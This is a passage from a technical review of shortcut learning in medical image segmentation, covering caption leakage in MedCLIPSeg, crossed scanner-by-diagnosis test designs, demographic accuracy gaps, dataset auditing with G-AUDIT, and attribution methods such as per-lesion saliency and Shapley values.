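The average area that the model marked roughly doubled when the word changed from "small" to "medium", and doubled again with "large". Words absent from the training captions, such as "tiny" and "enormous", fell on the same scale. To test whether the word merely changed the threshold that a pixel's score must pass, Nataraj and colleagues gave the model no size word and adjusted the threshold instead. Even when they used each reference mask to find the best threshold for its image, the Dice score on images from unfamiliar hospitals was 70.98, compared with 74.49 for captions containing only the size word. The word "small" evidently helped the model discard false detections far from the polyp, which no threshold could remove without also removing the polyp.

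This explains why captions helped most with small lesions. Across colonoscopy and breast ultrasound, the gain from captions was 19.1 points for lesions covering less than 7.0 per cent of the image and only 2.7 points for those covering more than 17.9 per cent. The same word could also do harm, since 22 of the 681 colonoscopy images received an empty mask with their own captions and none did with the empty caption.

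An independent study by Liu, Zhu and Shi (2026), *Characterizing Text Branch Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Segmentation via Evidence Decoupling*, found a similar dependence on text but did not trace its origin. They trained their own models on captions released with MedCLIPSeg. Removing the text lowered one model's Dice score from 91.61 to 40.76 for brain tumours on MRI and from 82.43 to 54.50 for breast ultrasound, but only from 93.71 to 89.76 for skin lesions. A second model's score on the same skin images fell from 92.37 to 49.37.

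Liu and colleagues found that deleting the location from the caption hardly affected the brain tumour score, and suggest that the model used the type of tumour and the statement that one was present. The way the captions were made may also matter. According to the supplement to *MedCLIPSeg*, its caption program gives an image a "normal" caption if there is no lesion mask, so its captions can reveal whether there is anything to outline.

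Poudel and colleagues had seen part of the effect three years earlier. When they replaced size and location words with their opposites, their CRIS model did markedly worse, while their CLIPSeg model did about the same. They took this as a sign that CRIS had learned what the words meant. It probably had, but the words were derived from the mask, so understanding them gave the model part of the answer.

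### Retraining on edited captions

Editing captions at test time has a weakness similar to inpainting's, since a model trained on full captions may do badly with an empty or shortened one merely because it is unfamiliar. Nataraj and colleagues therefore retrained MedCLIPSeg on several versions of the captions, three times for each version. They evaluated every retrained model on the original test captions and set criteria for the results in advance, although for colonoscopy they wrote the criteria while the first model was already training.

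| Result | Colonoscopy | Chest X-ray | Breast ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text gain kept after training without extent | 37.4% | 9.0% | 39.1% |
| Text gain kept after training on extent only | 89.7% | 91.0% | 49.9% |
| Advantage with an empty caption of training without extent over training on full captions, in Dice points | 2.39 | 11.28 | 8.43 |

The models' dependence on extent came from their training captions. Mentioning extent in a test caption had no effect on models trained without that attribute. On colonoscopy and chest X-ray, training on extent alone kept about nine tenths of the gain from text. When the researchers paired each colonoscopy image with another image's caption during training, captions had almost no effect on the resulting model's output.

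The table's last row shows that models trained on full captions were worse at segmenting from the image alone. Unfamiliarity with empty captions cannot explain this, because the models trained on captions without extent had no empty captions in training either. Nor did the colonoscopy models trained on other images' captions, and they outscored the full-caption models by 3.14 points. Most likely, a model that can get the size from the caption learns less about judging it from the image.

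Results varied between training runs. Of the three colonoscopy models trained on size words alone, one gained 3.1 points from captions, while the other two gained 6.1 and 7.5. The published models depended more on captions than the retrained ones. On colonoscopy, the text gain was 14.02 points for the published model and 6.18 for the retrained models. Retraining shows how this dependence can arise but does not fully explain why it is so strong in the published models.

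### The weaker result on breast ultrasound

On breast ultrasound, the size word was only one of several clues. Of the 65 test captions that describe a lesion, 30 also name the diagnosis ("benign" or "malignant"), always correctly. The size word alone recovered 30.6 per cent of the text gain on these images, while the size word and diagnosis together recovered 69.7 per cent. Training on the size word alone preserved only half of the gain, short of the three quarters the researchers had set as their criterion.

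The captions also indicate whether an image contains a lesion, and 13 of the 78 test images have none. That explains why another image's caption was worse here than an empty one. It could describe a lesion that was absent or indicate that there was none when one was present.

These figures are also less certain than those for colonoscopy. Fifteen of the 65 lesion images nearly duplicate a training or validation image. Without them, the share recovered by the size word alone was 20.4 per cent, with a confidence interval from below zero to 63 per cent. The breast ultrasound results support the general finding that captions revealed information about the mask, but they do not show that this information was mainly about extent.

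### Predicting lesion area from the words alone

Leakage of this kind can show up before anyone trains a segmentation model. Nataraj and colleagues fitted a simple regression that predicts the logarithm of a lesion's area from the words and word pairs in its caption. It never receives the image, and they scored it only on captions that they had left out when fitting it. If z is the true log area, ẑ the prediction and z̄ the mean over all lesions, the score is

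R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)².

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the mean. R² was between 0.54 and 0.77 on six of the seven test sets. When captions were shuffled between images, it was never above zero.

The exception was CVC-300, with an R² of 0.24. In that set, 58 of the 60 captions contain the word "small", so the word can hardly distinguish one polyp from another. MedCLIPSeg still depended on the size word, which alone recovered 85.9 per cent of the text gain. A low R² therefore does not prove that captions are harmless.

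A high score does not prove that a model uses the leaked information, either. Within a dataset, caption versions with higher scores produced models with larger text gains, but this pattern did not hold across datasets. Colonoscopy captions without the size word scored 0.37 and preserved 37.4 per cent of the gain, whereas chest X-ray captions without the zones scored 0.47 and preserved only 9.0 per cent.

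### Performance without help from the mask

On the five colonoscopy test sets combined, the published MedCLIPSeg model scored 77.23 with its captions and 63.21 with the empty caption, a difference of about 14 points. The second score underestimates what a model can do from the image alone, because this model had learned to rely on captions. The same design trained without any text scored 72.65, only about 4.6 points below the model with captions, or about a third of the 14-point difference.

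Nataraj and colleagues also built a model, ExtentSeg, that estimates the polyp's size from the image. It first processes the image without size information to estimate how likely the polyp is to belong to each of 20 size classes, then processes the image again with that estimate as an extra input. ExtentSeg scored 74.59, the best of the methods they tried that had no access to the test mask, but 2.63 points below the published model with its captions.

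When the researchers gave ExtentSeg the true size class, it scored 75.85, almost the same as a retrained MedCLIPSeg with full captions (76.00). A 20-level size code with no language could therefore replace the captions. It is less clear that estimating the size from the image helps. A version without the size input scored 74.09, and on images from unfamiliar hospitals, the difference between this version and the one that estimates size was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers tested ExtentSeg only on colonoscopy.

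### Prompts that a clinician could supply

Many segmentation models accept a prompt from the user, such as a box around the target or a point inside it. Researchers usually test these models with boxes and points computed from the reference mask. A box can reveal more about a lesion's extent than the word "small" does, so these tests might have the same flaw.

Nataraj and colleagues judge whether a prompt is legitimate by what it represents. A simulated box represents something a real user will do, since a clinician who can see the lesion can draw a box around it without having its mask. The resulting score measures how well the model outlines a lesion that someone has already found, though it may be too optimistic if the simulated boxes fit more tightly than those a busy clinician would draw. An organ's name is also a legitimate prompt, because it specifies what to outline without revealing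 anything about the particular mask.

A caption with an exact size word stands in for a clinical description that is uncertain and often unrecorded. The meanings may also differ, because a doctor who calls a polyp small usually means its physical size, while the benchmark's word depends on how much of the image the polyp fills, and so on how close the camera was. Descriptions written by clinicians without access to the masks might still help a model, but Nataraj and colleagues did not test any.

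The same distinction applies to calipers. A program that outlines the fetal head after the sonographer has measured it may reasonably use the calipers, because they are available every time. For a program that highlights the head during the live scan, they are a shortcut, because the sonographer has not placed them yet.

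## Hospital, scanner and patient group: tests that change the population or the acquisition

A researcher who suspects that a model relies on caliper marks or a size word can remove them and run the model again. A scanner's effects or a hospital's mix of patients are much harder to remove because they affect the whole image. Researchers instead test the model on other patients or machines and try to work out why the score changes.

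### What an external test set can show

An external test set shows whether a model works elsewhere, but not why it fails. The cause could be a shortcut, an unfamiliar scanner, patients with smaller or fainter lesions, or experts who draw reference masks differently. Truzman and colleagues had to train new models to rule out just one explanation for their stroke model's failure on outside scans.

Differences in how experts draw masks are easy to overlook. In *Rethinking Generalization*, Nichyporuk, Cardinell and colleagues (2022) studied them in multiple sclerosis, where lesions fade gradually into healthy tissue and annotators must partly choose where to draw the edge. Annotators may outline many small lesions if their hospital counts lesions, or fewer, larger ones if it measures lesion volume. A model trained on one hospital's masks would score lower against the other's, even on identical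 scans.

The study used MRI scans from six clinical trials, with 390 patients from each. Scanner differences were unlikely to explain any drop in performance, because each trial had used about 80 scanners and the researchers had processed all the images in the same way. Experts had made the reference masks by correcting a computer program's output, but the program's version differed between trials.

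A network trained on one trial had a Dice score of 0.784 on that trial's test patients, but only 0.681, 0.647 and 0.646 on those of three others. Part of the drop occurred because those three trials were harder. Networks trained on them scored 0.730, 0.699 and 0.742 on their own test patients, so training on a different trial lowered the score by 0.05 to 0.10. The six trials fell into two groups, and networks did well on other trials in their own group. The groups matched the version of the labelling program better than the type of disease, since two trials of the same type of multiple sclerosis fell into different groups.

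The researchers also trained one network on all six trials, with a small set of trial-specific parameters. On the first trial's test patients, it scored 0.787 with that trial's parameters and 0.694 with another trial's. The scans and reference masks were the same both times, so neither a new scanner nor different patients can explain the difference. A developer who sees a drop at a new hospital could check whether different annotation rules contributed to it by asking an expert to redraw some of the masks by the training set's rules.

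A good external score is also ambiguous, because an external test set can reveal a shortcut only if the cue is less reliable there than in the training data. If both hospitals usually insert a chest drain before taking the X-ray, the drain-dependent model will do well at both.

Scanning the same people on two machines can separate the effect of the scanner from that of the patients. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* recommends comparisons of this kind, which keep the biology fixed. If the score drops on the second machine, the disease cannot be the reason. However, the second scanner's images might just be harder for the model to segment. To test whether the model uses the scanner as a clue to the answer, a researcher needs patients for whom the usual link between scanner and answer doesn't hold.

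### Crossing lesion type with scanner

Suppose a hospital has one MRI scanner in its cancer clinic (A) and another near the emergency department (B). A model has to outline each lesion and label it "tumour" or "infarct". In the training set, 90 per cent of tumour patients were scanned on A and 90 per cent of stroke patients on B. An ordinary test set has the same proportions, while a crossed test set has equal numbers of all four combinations of scanner and diagnosis. The table gives invented Dice scores for two models.

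| Test patients | Share of ordinary test set | Model that uses the tissue | Model that also uses the scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, scanner A | 45% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Tumour, scanner B | 5% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Infarct, scanner A | 5% | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Infarct, scanner B | 45% | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Mean, ordinary test set | | 0.825 | 0.845 |
| Mean, crossed test set | | 0.825 | 0.725 |

The ordinary test set favours the model that also uses the scanner, and the crossed test set favours the other. The model that uses only the tissue also does worse on scanner B, by 0.10 for both kinds of lesion, perhaps because B's images are noisier. To separate noise from a shortcut, we can subtract the mean score for the unusual pairings from the mean for the usual ones:

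gap = (tumour on A + infarct on B) / 2 − (tumour on B + infarct on A) / 2.

This gives 0.825 − 0.825 = 0 for the tissue model and 0.875 − 0.575 = 0.30 for the other model. Each half of the formula contains both scanners and both lesion types, so the effects of a scanner that is equally noisy for all patients and a lesion type that is harder to outline on both scanners cancel out.

The gap could still come from the patients or scans in the unusual pairings if they are harder to segment. Patients with a tumour who were scanned near the emergency department may have arrived with bleeding around it, which makes the tumour harder to outline. Scanner B might also run a type of scan that shows infarcts well and tumours badly. To check, a researcher can train a second network on equal numbers of all four combinations, keeping the training set the same size. If its gap on the same test patients is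 also about 0.30, the patients or the scans are the likely cause. If the gap nearly disappears, the pairing in the original training data was responsible.

### Experiments with breast MRI, birds and pets

In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) deliberately created links of this kind in real breast MRI scans. Their network classified each slice as containing a tumour or not, rather than segmenting it. In one experiment, all the training slices with a tumour came from scanners with one magnetic field strength (1.5 or 3 tesla), and all those without came from scanners with the other. The validation slices had the same pairing, but the test slices, which came from 150 randomly chosen patients, did not.

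The researchers examined more than 100 recorded features and reported the most interesting ones. These are the results for a convolutional network, ResNet-50.

| Feature paired with the tumour label | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (600 training patients) | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Type of surgery | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Menopause status | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Ethnicity | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Magnetic field strength | 0.99 | 0.52 |
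| Image upright or upside down | 1.00 | 0.52 |

When the pairing involved field strength or orientation, the network learned it and did barely better than guessing on the test set. Ten repetitions with different patients gave much the same result. Field strength is the more worrying case because people cannot see the difference in the images, whereas the researchers created the upside-down images themselves by flipping them. The type of surgery had little effect, so a strong link in the data does not always become a shortcut. A validation accuracy of 0.99 is suspicious if ordinary training gives 0.76 on the same task.

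The pairing in these experiments had no exceptions, so nothing in the training data favoured the tumour over the field strength as a cue. *MIMM-X* (Fay, 2025), also a study of medical classification, used a pairing that held for 90 per cent of the training images. Its tests included a balanced set and an inverted set, in which the pairing was reversed. A model that does as well on the inverted set as on the validation set has avoided the shortcut.

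Achara and colleagues applied the crossed design to segmentation, using photographs of cats and dogs as well as the land birds and water birds. The skewed cat and dog training set had 792 indoor cats, 792 outdoor dogs, 42 outdoor cats and 42 indoor dogs, while the balanced set had 417 of each combination. They then tested both trained networks on 125 photographs of each combination.

They divided the pixels of each reference animal into three shares:

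- correct: pixels with the right animal's label,
- flipped: pixels with the other animal's label,
- missed: pixels labelled as background.

The shares add up to 1. They distinguish errors that a Dice score for each class does not. In the hospital example, a model that outlines an infarct perfectly but labels it a tumour and a model that outlines nothing both have a Dice score of 0 for infarct. The flipped share is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. Rassekh's swapped and lost shares for the kidneys separate errors in a similar way.

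With ordinary training, skewed data raised a convolutional network's flipped share on the pets from 8.4 to 11.6 per cent, while the missed share stayed at about 11 per cent. Achara and colleagues tried two network designs with four training methods each, and skewed data raised the flipped share in all eight cases for the birds but in only six for the pets. The bird pictures combine birds and backgrounds from different photographs, so they may exaggerate how strongly a network uses the background in real photographs.

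Two of the training methods are meant to reduce dependence on the background, one by giving more weight to whichever combination the network performs worst on, and the other by mixing pieces of different backgrounds. On the skewed bird data, each lowered the convolutional network's flipped share by less than one percentage point, far less than balanced data did.

Achara and colleagues also replaced the scenery with a uniform colour at test time. Networks trained on skewed bird data still tended to flip more pixels than those trained on balanced data. The networks trained on skewed data had probably learned less about telling the birds apart, much as the models trained with full captions had learned less about judging size from the image. In the reverse test, which filled in the bird and kept the scenery, the networks could still locate the bird well. This result is harder to interpret because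 the uniform patch had the bird's exact shape.

Neither study is a crossed test of medical segmentation. Such a test would apply the three shares from Achara and colleagues to data like those of Won and colleagues, but with reference masks instead of yes-or-no labels.

### Unequal accuracy between groups of patients

Comparing patient groups can reveal unfairness without revealing a shortcut. In *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation*, Danaee, Niethammer and colleagues (2025) studied the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in each half of the brain, using scans of healthy people aged 22 to 35. A neuroanatomist had drawn the reference masks by hand.

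One study compared three neural networks (nnU-Net, CoTr and UNesT) with an older method, ANTs. ANTs takes brain scans that an expert has already labelled, called atlases, warps each one to fit the new scan, and combines their labels by a weighted vote. The researchers made four versions of each method, each using scans from only one group: black women, black men, white women or white men. Each version of a network was trained on 30 to 33 scans, and each version of ANTs used 10 atlases. They tested every version on 78 people from all four groups.

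Inequality is the sum of the absolute differences between each of the four groups' mean Dice scores and the overall mean. The table shows the range across the four versions of each method for the right nucleus accumbens. The last column gives the estimated gain from training on people of the same race as the test person but the opposite sex.

| Method | Overall Dice | Sum of group differences | Gain from same race |
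|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | 0.862–0.867 | 0.025–0.032 | 0.000 |
| CoTr | 0.858–0.863 | 0.027–0.032 | 0.002 |
| UNesT | 0.801–0.832 | 0.032–0.060 | 0.008 |
| ANTs | 0.781–0.820 | 0.029–0.113 | 0.021 |

The gain was clear for ANTs and borderline for UNesT. On the left side, the figures were similar (0.022 for ANTs and 0.011 for UNesT). Matching sex alone made no significant difference for any method.

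The mismatch affected white women more than black women. With atlases from white men, ANTs scored 0.81 on white women and 0.82 on black women. With atlases from black men, it scored 0.74 and 0.80. A mixed set of 40 atlases did not make it fairer, because the mean for white women was again 0.74. But their scores had a standard deviation of 0.18, compared with 0.05 for a mixed set of 10. One complete failure among the 19 white women would be enough to produce that spread, so this result may have little to do with race.

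The inequality could also affect research that uses the masks. The volume of the nucleus accumbens differed between black and white participants in the hand-drawn masks, but in the automatic masks the difference was significant only for the CoTr version trained on black women, and only on the left side.

These results show unequal accuracy, but they do not establish that the models used a shortcut. The study did not identify a cue that the models relied on or test them with one removed. ANTs had the largest same-race effect, yet it does not learn a rule from training data. It probably did worse because the atlases fitted some brains less well. A neural network can likewise do badly on anatomy that was rare in its training data without relying on a misleading cue. Danaee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot pinpoint the source of the differences because the methods use many different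 settings, but they suggest that nnU-Net's strong augmentation made it more robust.

Research on heart MRI has gone further towards finding a cause. *Fairness in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2022) reported mean Dice scores of about 94 per cent for White people and 86 to 89 per cent for minority ethnic groups, in a dataset that was 81 per cent White. *An investigation into the causes of race bias in AI-based cine CMR* (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2024) then compared 218 Black people with 218 White people, matched by sex and approximate age.

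A classifier trained to predict race was right 95.9 per cent of the time from the whole image and 91.3 per cent with the heart blurred, but only 55.4 per cent from an image cropped around the heart. Most of the difference between the racial groups therefore lay outside the heart, for instance in the fat under the skin. Training nnU-Net on cropped images narrowed the gap in Dice scores between the groups but did not close it.

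This is better evidence than a gap alone, because the researchers removed a suspected source of information and the gap changed. It still doesn't prove a shortcut, since cropping may have made the whole task easier, leaving less room for a gap. Lee and colleagues also tested scan year as a rival explanation, because White participants had been scanned in earlier years on average and scan year was related to the Dice score among Black participants. Matching the groups by scan year did not change the result.

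### Replacing a scan's feature statistics

All these tests need other patients or new training runs. Le, Tran and Le (2026), in *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets*, instead alter a scan's apparent origin inside a finished network. Their method, counterfactual context transport, works on the network's feature maps, which record how strongly each filter responds at each position. The mean and standard deviation of a map partly reflect the scan's overall style, such as its contrast. The method replaces them with those of a training scan:

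F′ = σ′ × (F − μ) / σ + μ′.

Here F is the value at one position, μ and σ are the map's own mean and standard deviation, and μ′ and σ′ come from the training scan, called the donor. The spatial pattern within each map stays the same. Le and colleagues make this replacement at five levels of the network, using four donors that differ widely from one another. This gives four altered masks for each test scan, and the score is

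disagreement = 1 − mean Dice between the altered masks and the original mask.

If the altered masks have Dice scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70 with the original, the mean is 0.85 and the disagreement is 0.15. The actual method also averages over three tumour regions. The calculation needs no reference mask, so a hospital could use it to choose which masks an expert should check.

Le and colleagues tested this on gliomas, a type of brain tumour, in two public collections. They trained networks on each collection and tested them on both. In each of the four resulting settings, they counted the worst 20 per cent of masks as failures. They compared their score with entropy, which measures the network's uncertainty within the tumour it has marked, and with the disagreement among an ensemble of three separately trained networks.

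| Warning signal | Networks needed | Mean AUROC | Failures found by checking 20% of scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 0.836 | 56.2% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 3 | 0.872 | 65.2% |
| Context transport | 1 | 0.873 | 63.8% |
| Context transport and entropy | 1 | 0.891 | 67.4% |

Context transport did as well as the ensemble while using only a single network, but the ranking of the two is uncertain. In one setting, context transport had an AUROC (another name for AUC) of 0.842 (95 per cent interval 0.71 to 0.94), and the ensemble had 0.808 (0.64 to 0.95). Le and colleagues also chose the combination with entropy on the same data they used to evaluate it, so the combination needs testing on new patients.

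The method is more useful for finding bad masks than for proving that a model relies on the scanner. The statistics carry information about the disease as well as the scan: a simple classifier could use them to identify a tumour's grade, a measure of how aggressive it is, with a balanced accuracy of 0.77 (chance is 0.50). Swapping the statistics may therefore change information about the tumour too. The score remained useful when Le and colleagues calculated the statistics from outside the predicted tumour, which reduces this concern but does not remove it, because tissue there may also be diseased.

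The choice of donors is another limit. If every training scan has a particular cue in its statistics, so does every donor, and the test cannot show what happens without that cue. The method is also poorly suited to cues such as position, because it preserves the spatial pattern.

Another result makes a shortcut less likely to be the main cause of the failures. Le and colleagues trained a network to keep its mask stable when the statistics changed. This did not consistently improve its masks, and it weakened the warning signal. If dependence on the statistics had caused most of the bad masks, reducing it should have helped. An unstable mask may often just indicate a difficult scan. The training may also have removed something useful. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns that scanner and hospital can be related to disease severity, so forcing a model to ignore them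 may discard real information.

### Auditing the dataset before training

A developer can also look for likely shortcuts before training a model. In August 2026 newspapers reported on G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe how it works. For each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of the image, it measures two things:

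- Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the correct label. It is based on mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y|A), the amount by which knowing the attribute A reduces uncertainty about the label Y.
- Detectability is how well a network can work out the attribute from the image.

An attribute is a likely shortcut only if a model can detect it in the image and it is associated with the label. A model can't use the year of an image if it can't detect the year, and an obvious watermark doesn't help if it is equally common with every label. Where the disease affects the image, the tool trains separate networks for each label, so that they cannot guess the attribute just by recognising the disease.

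Drenkow and colleagues ran the tool on ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images labelled benign or malignant.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The network could detect the images' original height and width even though they all had the same size when it received them. These attributes are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath, one of the developers, describes the danger of training a model on images in which the camera and the presence of a ruler predict cancer, then using it with a smartphone.

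To judge whether a utility as small as 0.05 matters, the researchers added an artificial, easily visible mark to the images and trained a classifier at each of several levels of the mark's utility. They then reversed the link between mark and label in the test set. When the mark's utility matched that of the real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a rough worst case, because real attributes are harder to detect than the mark and a new hospital will rarely reverse the link completely.

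The tool identifies potential shortcuts in the data but cannot show that a particular model uses them. It also can't determine whether an attribute is medically relevant. Age has some utility here, and a doctor might reasonably consider it, so Drenkow and colleagues leave that decision to experts. The tool can detect an unrecorded cue, such as a ruler that appears in the image but not in its metadata, only through a recorded attribute related to it.

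None of the published tests involved segmentation, but the idea should work for segmentation if the developer replaces the diagnosis with a property of the reference mask, such as its area, its position or whether it is empty. Nataraj and colleagues similarly predicted a lesion's area from its caption. For chest drains, the most revealing property would be whether the mask is empty.

An audit of this kind would not replace separate scores for each patient group. Skin colour had a utility of 0.000 in the skin-lesion data, so it could not have served as a shortcut to the diagnosis. A model could still do worse on dark skin, as skin-lesion segmentation models did in a study that Danaee and colleagues cite.

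## Attribution maps and internal features as evidence

Unlike a dataset audit, attribution maps and internal features come from the trained model itself, so they seem to offer direct evidence of what it uses. A map, however, is mostly useful for suggesting what to test. Changing an internal feature and measuring the effect on the mask does test whether the model uses that feature, though the cause of an error may still be unclear.

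### Choosing which output to explain

A classifier produces one score for each class, so it is clear what an attribution map should explain. The simplest maps use gradients. The gradient for a voxel is the rate at which the "tumour" score changes as that voxel gets brighter, and the gradients for all the voxels form a map the size of the scan.

In segmentation, a block of 96 × 96 × 96 voxels has 884,736 scores, each with its own map of 884,736 gradients. A researcher could add up the scores and compute one map for the total, but Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues (2024), in *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*, found such maps hard to interpret because they mix the influences on every lesion in the scan.

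They instead compute one map per lesion. If Ω is the set of voxels in the lesion, the value of the map at input voxel v is

M(v) = (1/N) Σₙ Dₙ(v).

Here Dₙ(v) is the strongest gradient, positive or negative, that links the brightness of v to the score of any voxel in Ω. The sum runs over N = 50 copies of the scan with slight random noise, because a single gradient map can change a lot after a tiny change in the image. A voxel at one end of a large lesion hardly affects the score at the other end, so averaging over Ω would make the inputs to every large lesion look unimportant. Spagnolo and colleagues therefore take the strongest gradient instead of the mean.

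A researcher can also compute an attribution map for a summary of the whole mask, such as its Dice score. This map shows which inputs made the mask accurate, but computing it requires a reference mask. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) estimates the contributions of whole regions of a scan. Its maps looked similar for the Dice score and the number of correctly marked voxels. Using entire organs as regions hid variation within each organ.

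### What a multiple sclerosis model used

Spagnolo and colleagues applied their method to a 3D U-Net trained on MRI scans from a Swiss hospital. The network received FLAIR scans, on which multiple sclerosis lesions are bright, and MPRAGE scans, on which they are dark. For lesions the network found, the FLAIR map was mostly positive inside the lesion and negative around it, so a brighter lesion or darker surroundings would raise the score. The MPRAGE map showed the reverse. FLAIR had more influence, with a median positive gradient of 0.50 compared with a median negative gradient of −0.20 for MPRAGE.

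Clinicians would probably approve of this because FLAIR suppresses the signal from the fluid around the brain, making most white matter lesions easier to see.

The researchers then edited the scans of 10 patients. The network marked a lesion when they copied it into healthy white matter but not when they placed it outside the skull, even if they moved 3 mm of the surrounding tissue with it. In a larger test, they blanked everything except one lesion and gradually restored the tissue around it. The network detected all 178 lesions once they had restored 7 mm of surrounding tissue, and its scores stopped rising at 12 to 15 mm.

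Using the surroundings is also reasonable, since a lesion is abnormal only by comparison with the tissue near it. The distances are uncertain, though, because a patch of brain in an otherwise empty image is unlike anything in the training set, and the researchers had no control edit to measure the effect of the blanking itself. The result still suggests that this network did not need an intact opposite hemisphere to detect these lesions. The researchers counted a lesion as detected if a single voxel passed the threshold, so the result is little evidence of how good the outlines were.

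The maps may also help find errors. The median peak gradient on FLAIR was 2.00 for correctly detected lesions, 1.63 for false alarms, 1.20 for missed lesions and 0.47 for lesion-free regions. However, someone must first suspect a lesion that the model missed before they can compute its map.

### Shapley values for MRI contrasts

Radiologists usually talk about types of scan and not about single voxels. Ren, Heras Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Here Comes the Explanation*, therefore calculated how much each MRI contrast adds to the Dice score of a brain tumour model. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The value of contrast i is

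φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ D(S ∪ {i}) − D(S) ],

where n is the number of contrasts, S runs over every set of contrasts that leaves out i, and D(S) is the Dice score when the model receives only the contrasts in S.

With two contrasts, both weights are ½. Suppose a model scores 0 with no images, 0.50 with T1c alone, 0.60 with FLAIR alone and 0.80 with both. (T1c is a T1-weighted scan taken after an injection of contrast agent.) Then

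φ(T1c) = ½ (0.50 − 0) + ½ (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.35,

φ(FLAIR) = ½ (0.60 − 0) + ½ (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.45.

The two values add up to 0.80, the score with both contrasts, but they do not show how the contrasts work together. Two more invented models illustrate this.

| Model | T1c only | FLAIR only | Both | φ(T1c) | φ(FLAIR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either contrast is enough | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
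| Both contrasts are necessary | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The two models have the same Shapley values, even though a failed FLAIR scan makes the second useless and doesn't affect the first. Anyone who calculates Shapley values should also publish the score for each combination of contrasts, since four contrasts give only 16 combinations.

Ren and colleagues compared four network designs on data from 1,351 people with several kinds of brain tumour. The mean Dice scores all fell between 78.0 and 78.8 per cent. For both U-Net and Swin-UNETR, a transformer-based design, T1c and FLAIR had the highest values. This fits clinical practice, because T1c shows the part of the tumour that takes up contrast agent and FLAIR shows the swelling (oedema) around it.

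The designs differed in their use of T1n, the same type of scan taken before the injection. Its value was between about 0.02 and 0.16 higher for Swin-UNETR than for U-Net, depending on which fifth of the patients the researchers held out for testing. A radiologist would have some reason to prefer Swin-UNETR here, since the standard definition of enhancing tumour is tissue that is brighter after the injection than before. Ren and colleagues describe U-Net as biased towards T1c and FLAIR. But U-Net had the slightly better mean Dice score, so any harm from this bias must be confined to certain patients.

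In one patient, Swin-UNETR's Dice score was 25 per cent higher than U-Net's. The core of a metastasis, a tumour that has spread from elsewhere in the body, can be bright on FLAIR, like oedema. U-Net labelled too much of the tumour as oedema, as would be expected of a model that relies heavily on FLAIR. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one case chosen because the models differed, and in another case U-Net did better by 23 per cent.

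The values also varied between networks of the same design trained on different subsets of the patients. The means differed significantly across the five subsets in every statistical test. Some of this variation may come from the patients, because each network had its own test group, and with about 270 people per group, even small differences can be statistically significant. Even so, the study provides some evidence from segmentation that models with similar Dice scores can use different information.

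For the patient with the metastasis, the Shapley values conflicted with the results of Grad-CAM, a popular method that combines a layer's activity with its gradients. With Grad-CAM, Swin-UNETR appeared to rely more on T1c than on FLAIR. According to the Shapley values, T1c had a smaller effect than FLAIR and lowered the Dice score. Both results could be correct, because a model can respond strongly to a scan that makes its mask worse.

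### A map that follows the wrong prediction

Abuzeid, El-Bana and Al-Kabbany (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion from attribution maps in *XAI-Driven Diagnosis of Generalization Failure in State-Space Cerebrovascular Segmentation Models*. They trained U-Mamba, a recent relative of U-Net, to segment blood vessels in the brain on one collection of CT scans and tested it on another. The Dice score fell from 0.86 to 0.29. To find out why, they computed attribution maps, kept the areas above a threshold, and measured how much those areas overlapped with the true vessels and with the model's own prediction.

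| IoU of the attribution map with | Original collection | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| True vessels | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Model's predicted vessels | 0.52 | 0.28 |

Abuzeid and colleagues interpret low overlap with the ground truth, combined with moderate overlap with the prediction, as a sign of a spurious correlation. They believe the model relied on artefacts of its training data, such as noise, rather than on the anatomy.

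The attribution map may overlap the predicted mask more than the true vessels simply because the method was set to explain the prediction, and such a map should tend to follow the predicted mask wherever it lies. A Dice score of 0.29 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.29 / 1.71 = 0.17 between the prediction and the true vessels. A map identical to the prediction would therefore have an IoU of 1.00 with the prediction but only about 0.17 with the truth. Any badly wrong mask can produce this supposed sign of shortcut reasoning, whatever caused the mistake.

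The choice of method also matters. The researchers tried three versions and kept the one whose maps best matched the true vessels in the original collection, with an IoU of 0.47, compared with 0.19 and 0.01 for the other two. The model and the scans were the same each time, so the differences come entirely from how the maps were drawn.

The two collections also differ in ways that could cause a model with no shortcut to score poorly. Background noise was 3.4 times as high in the new scans, and the slices were about a third thinner. The new reference masks cover only the circle of Willis, a ring of arteries at the base of the brain, whereas the original masks included vessels from tiny branches to large aneurysms. Any vessels the model correctly marked outside the ring would have counted as errors.

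Adding noise to the original scans would show how much of the drop could come from noise alone. To establish that the model uses a shortcut, the researchers would have to name a cue that it relies on in place of the vessels and show that removing that cue changes the predicted mask.

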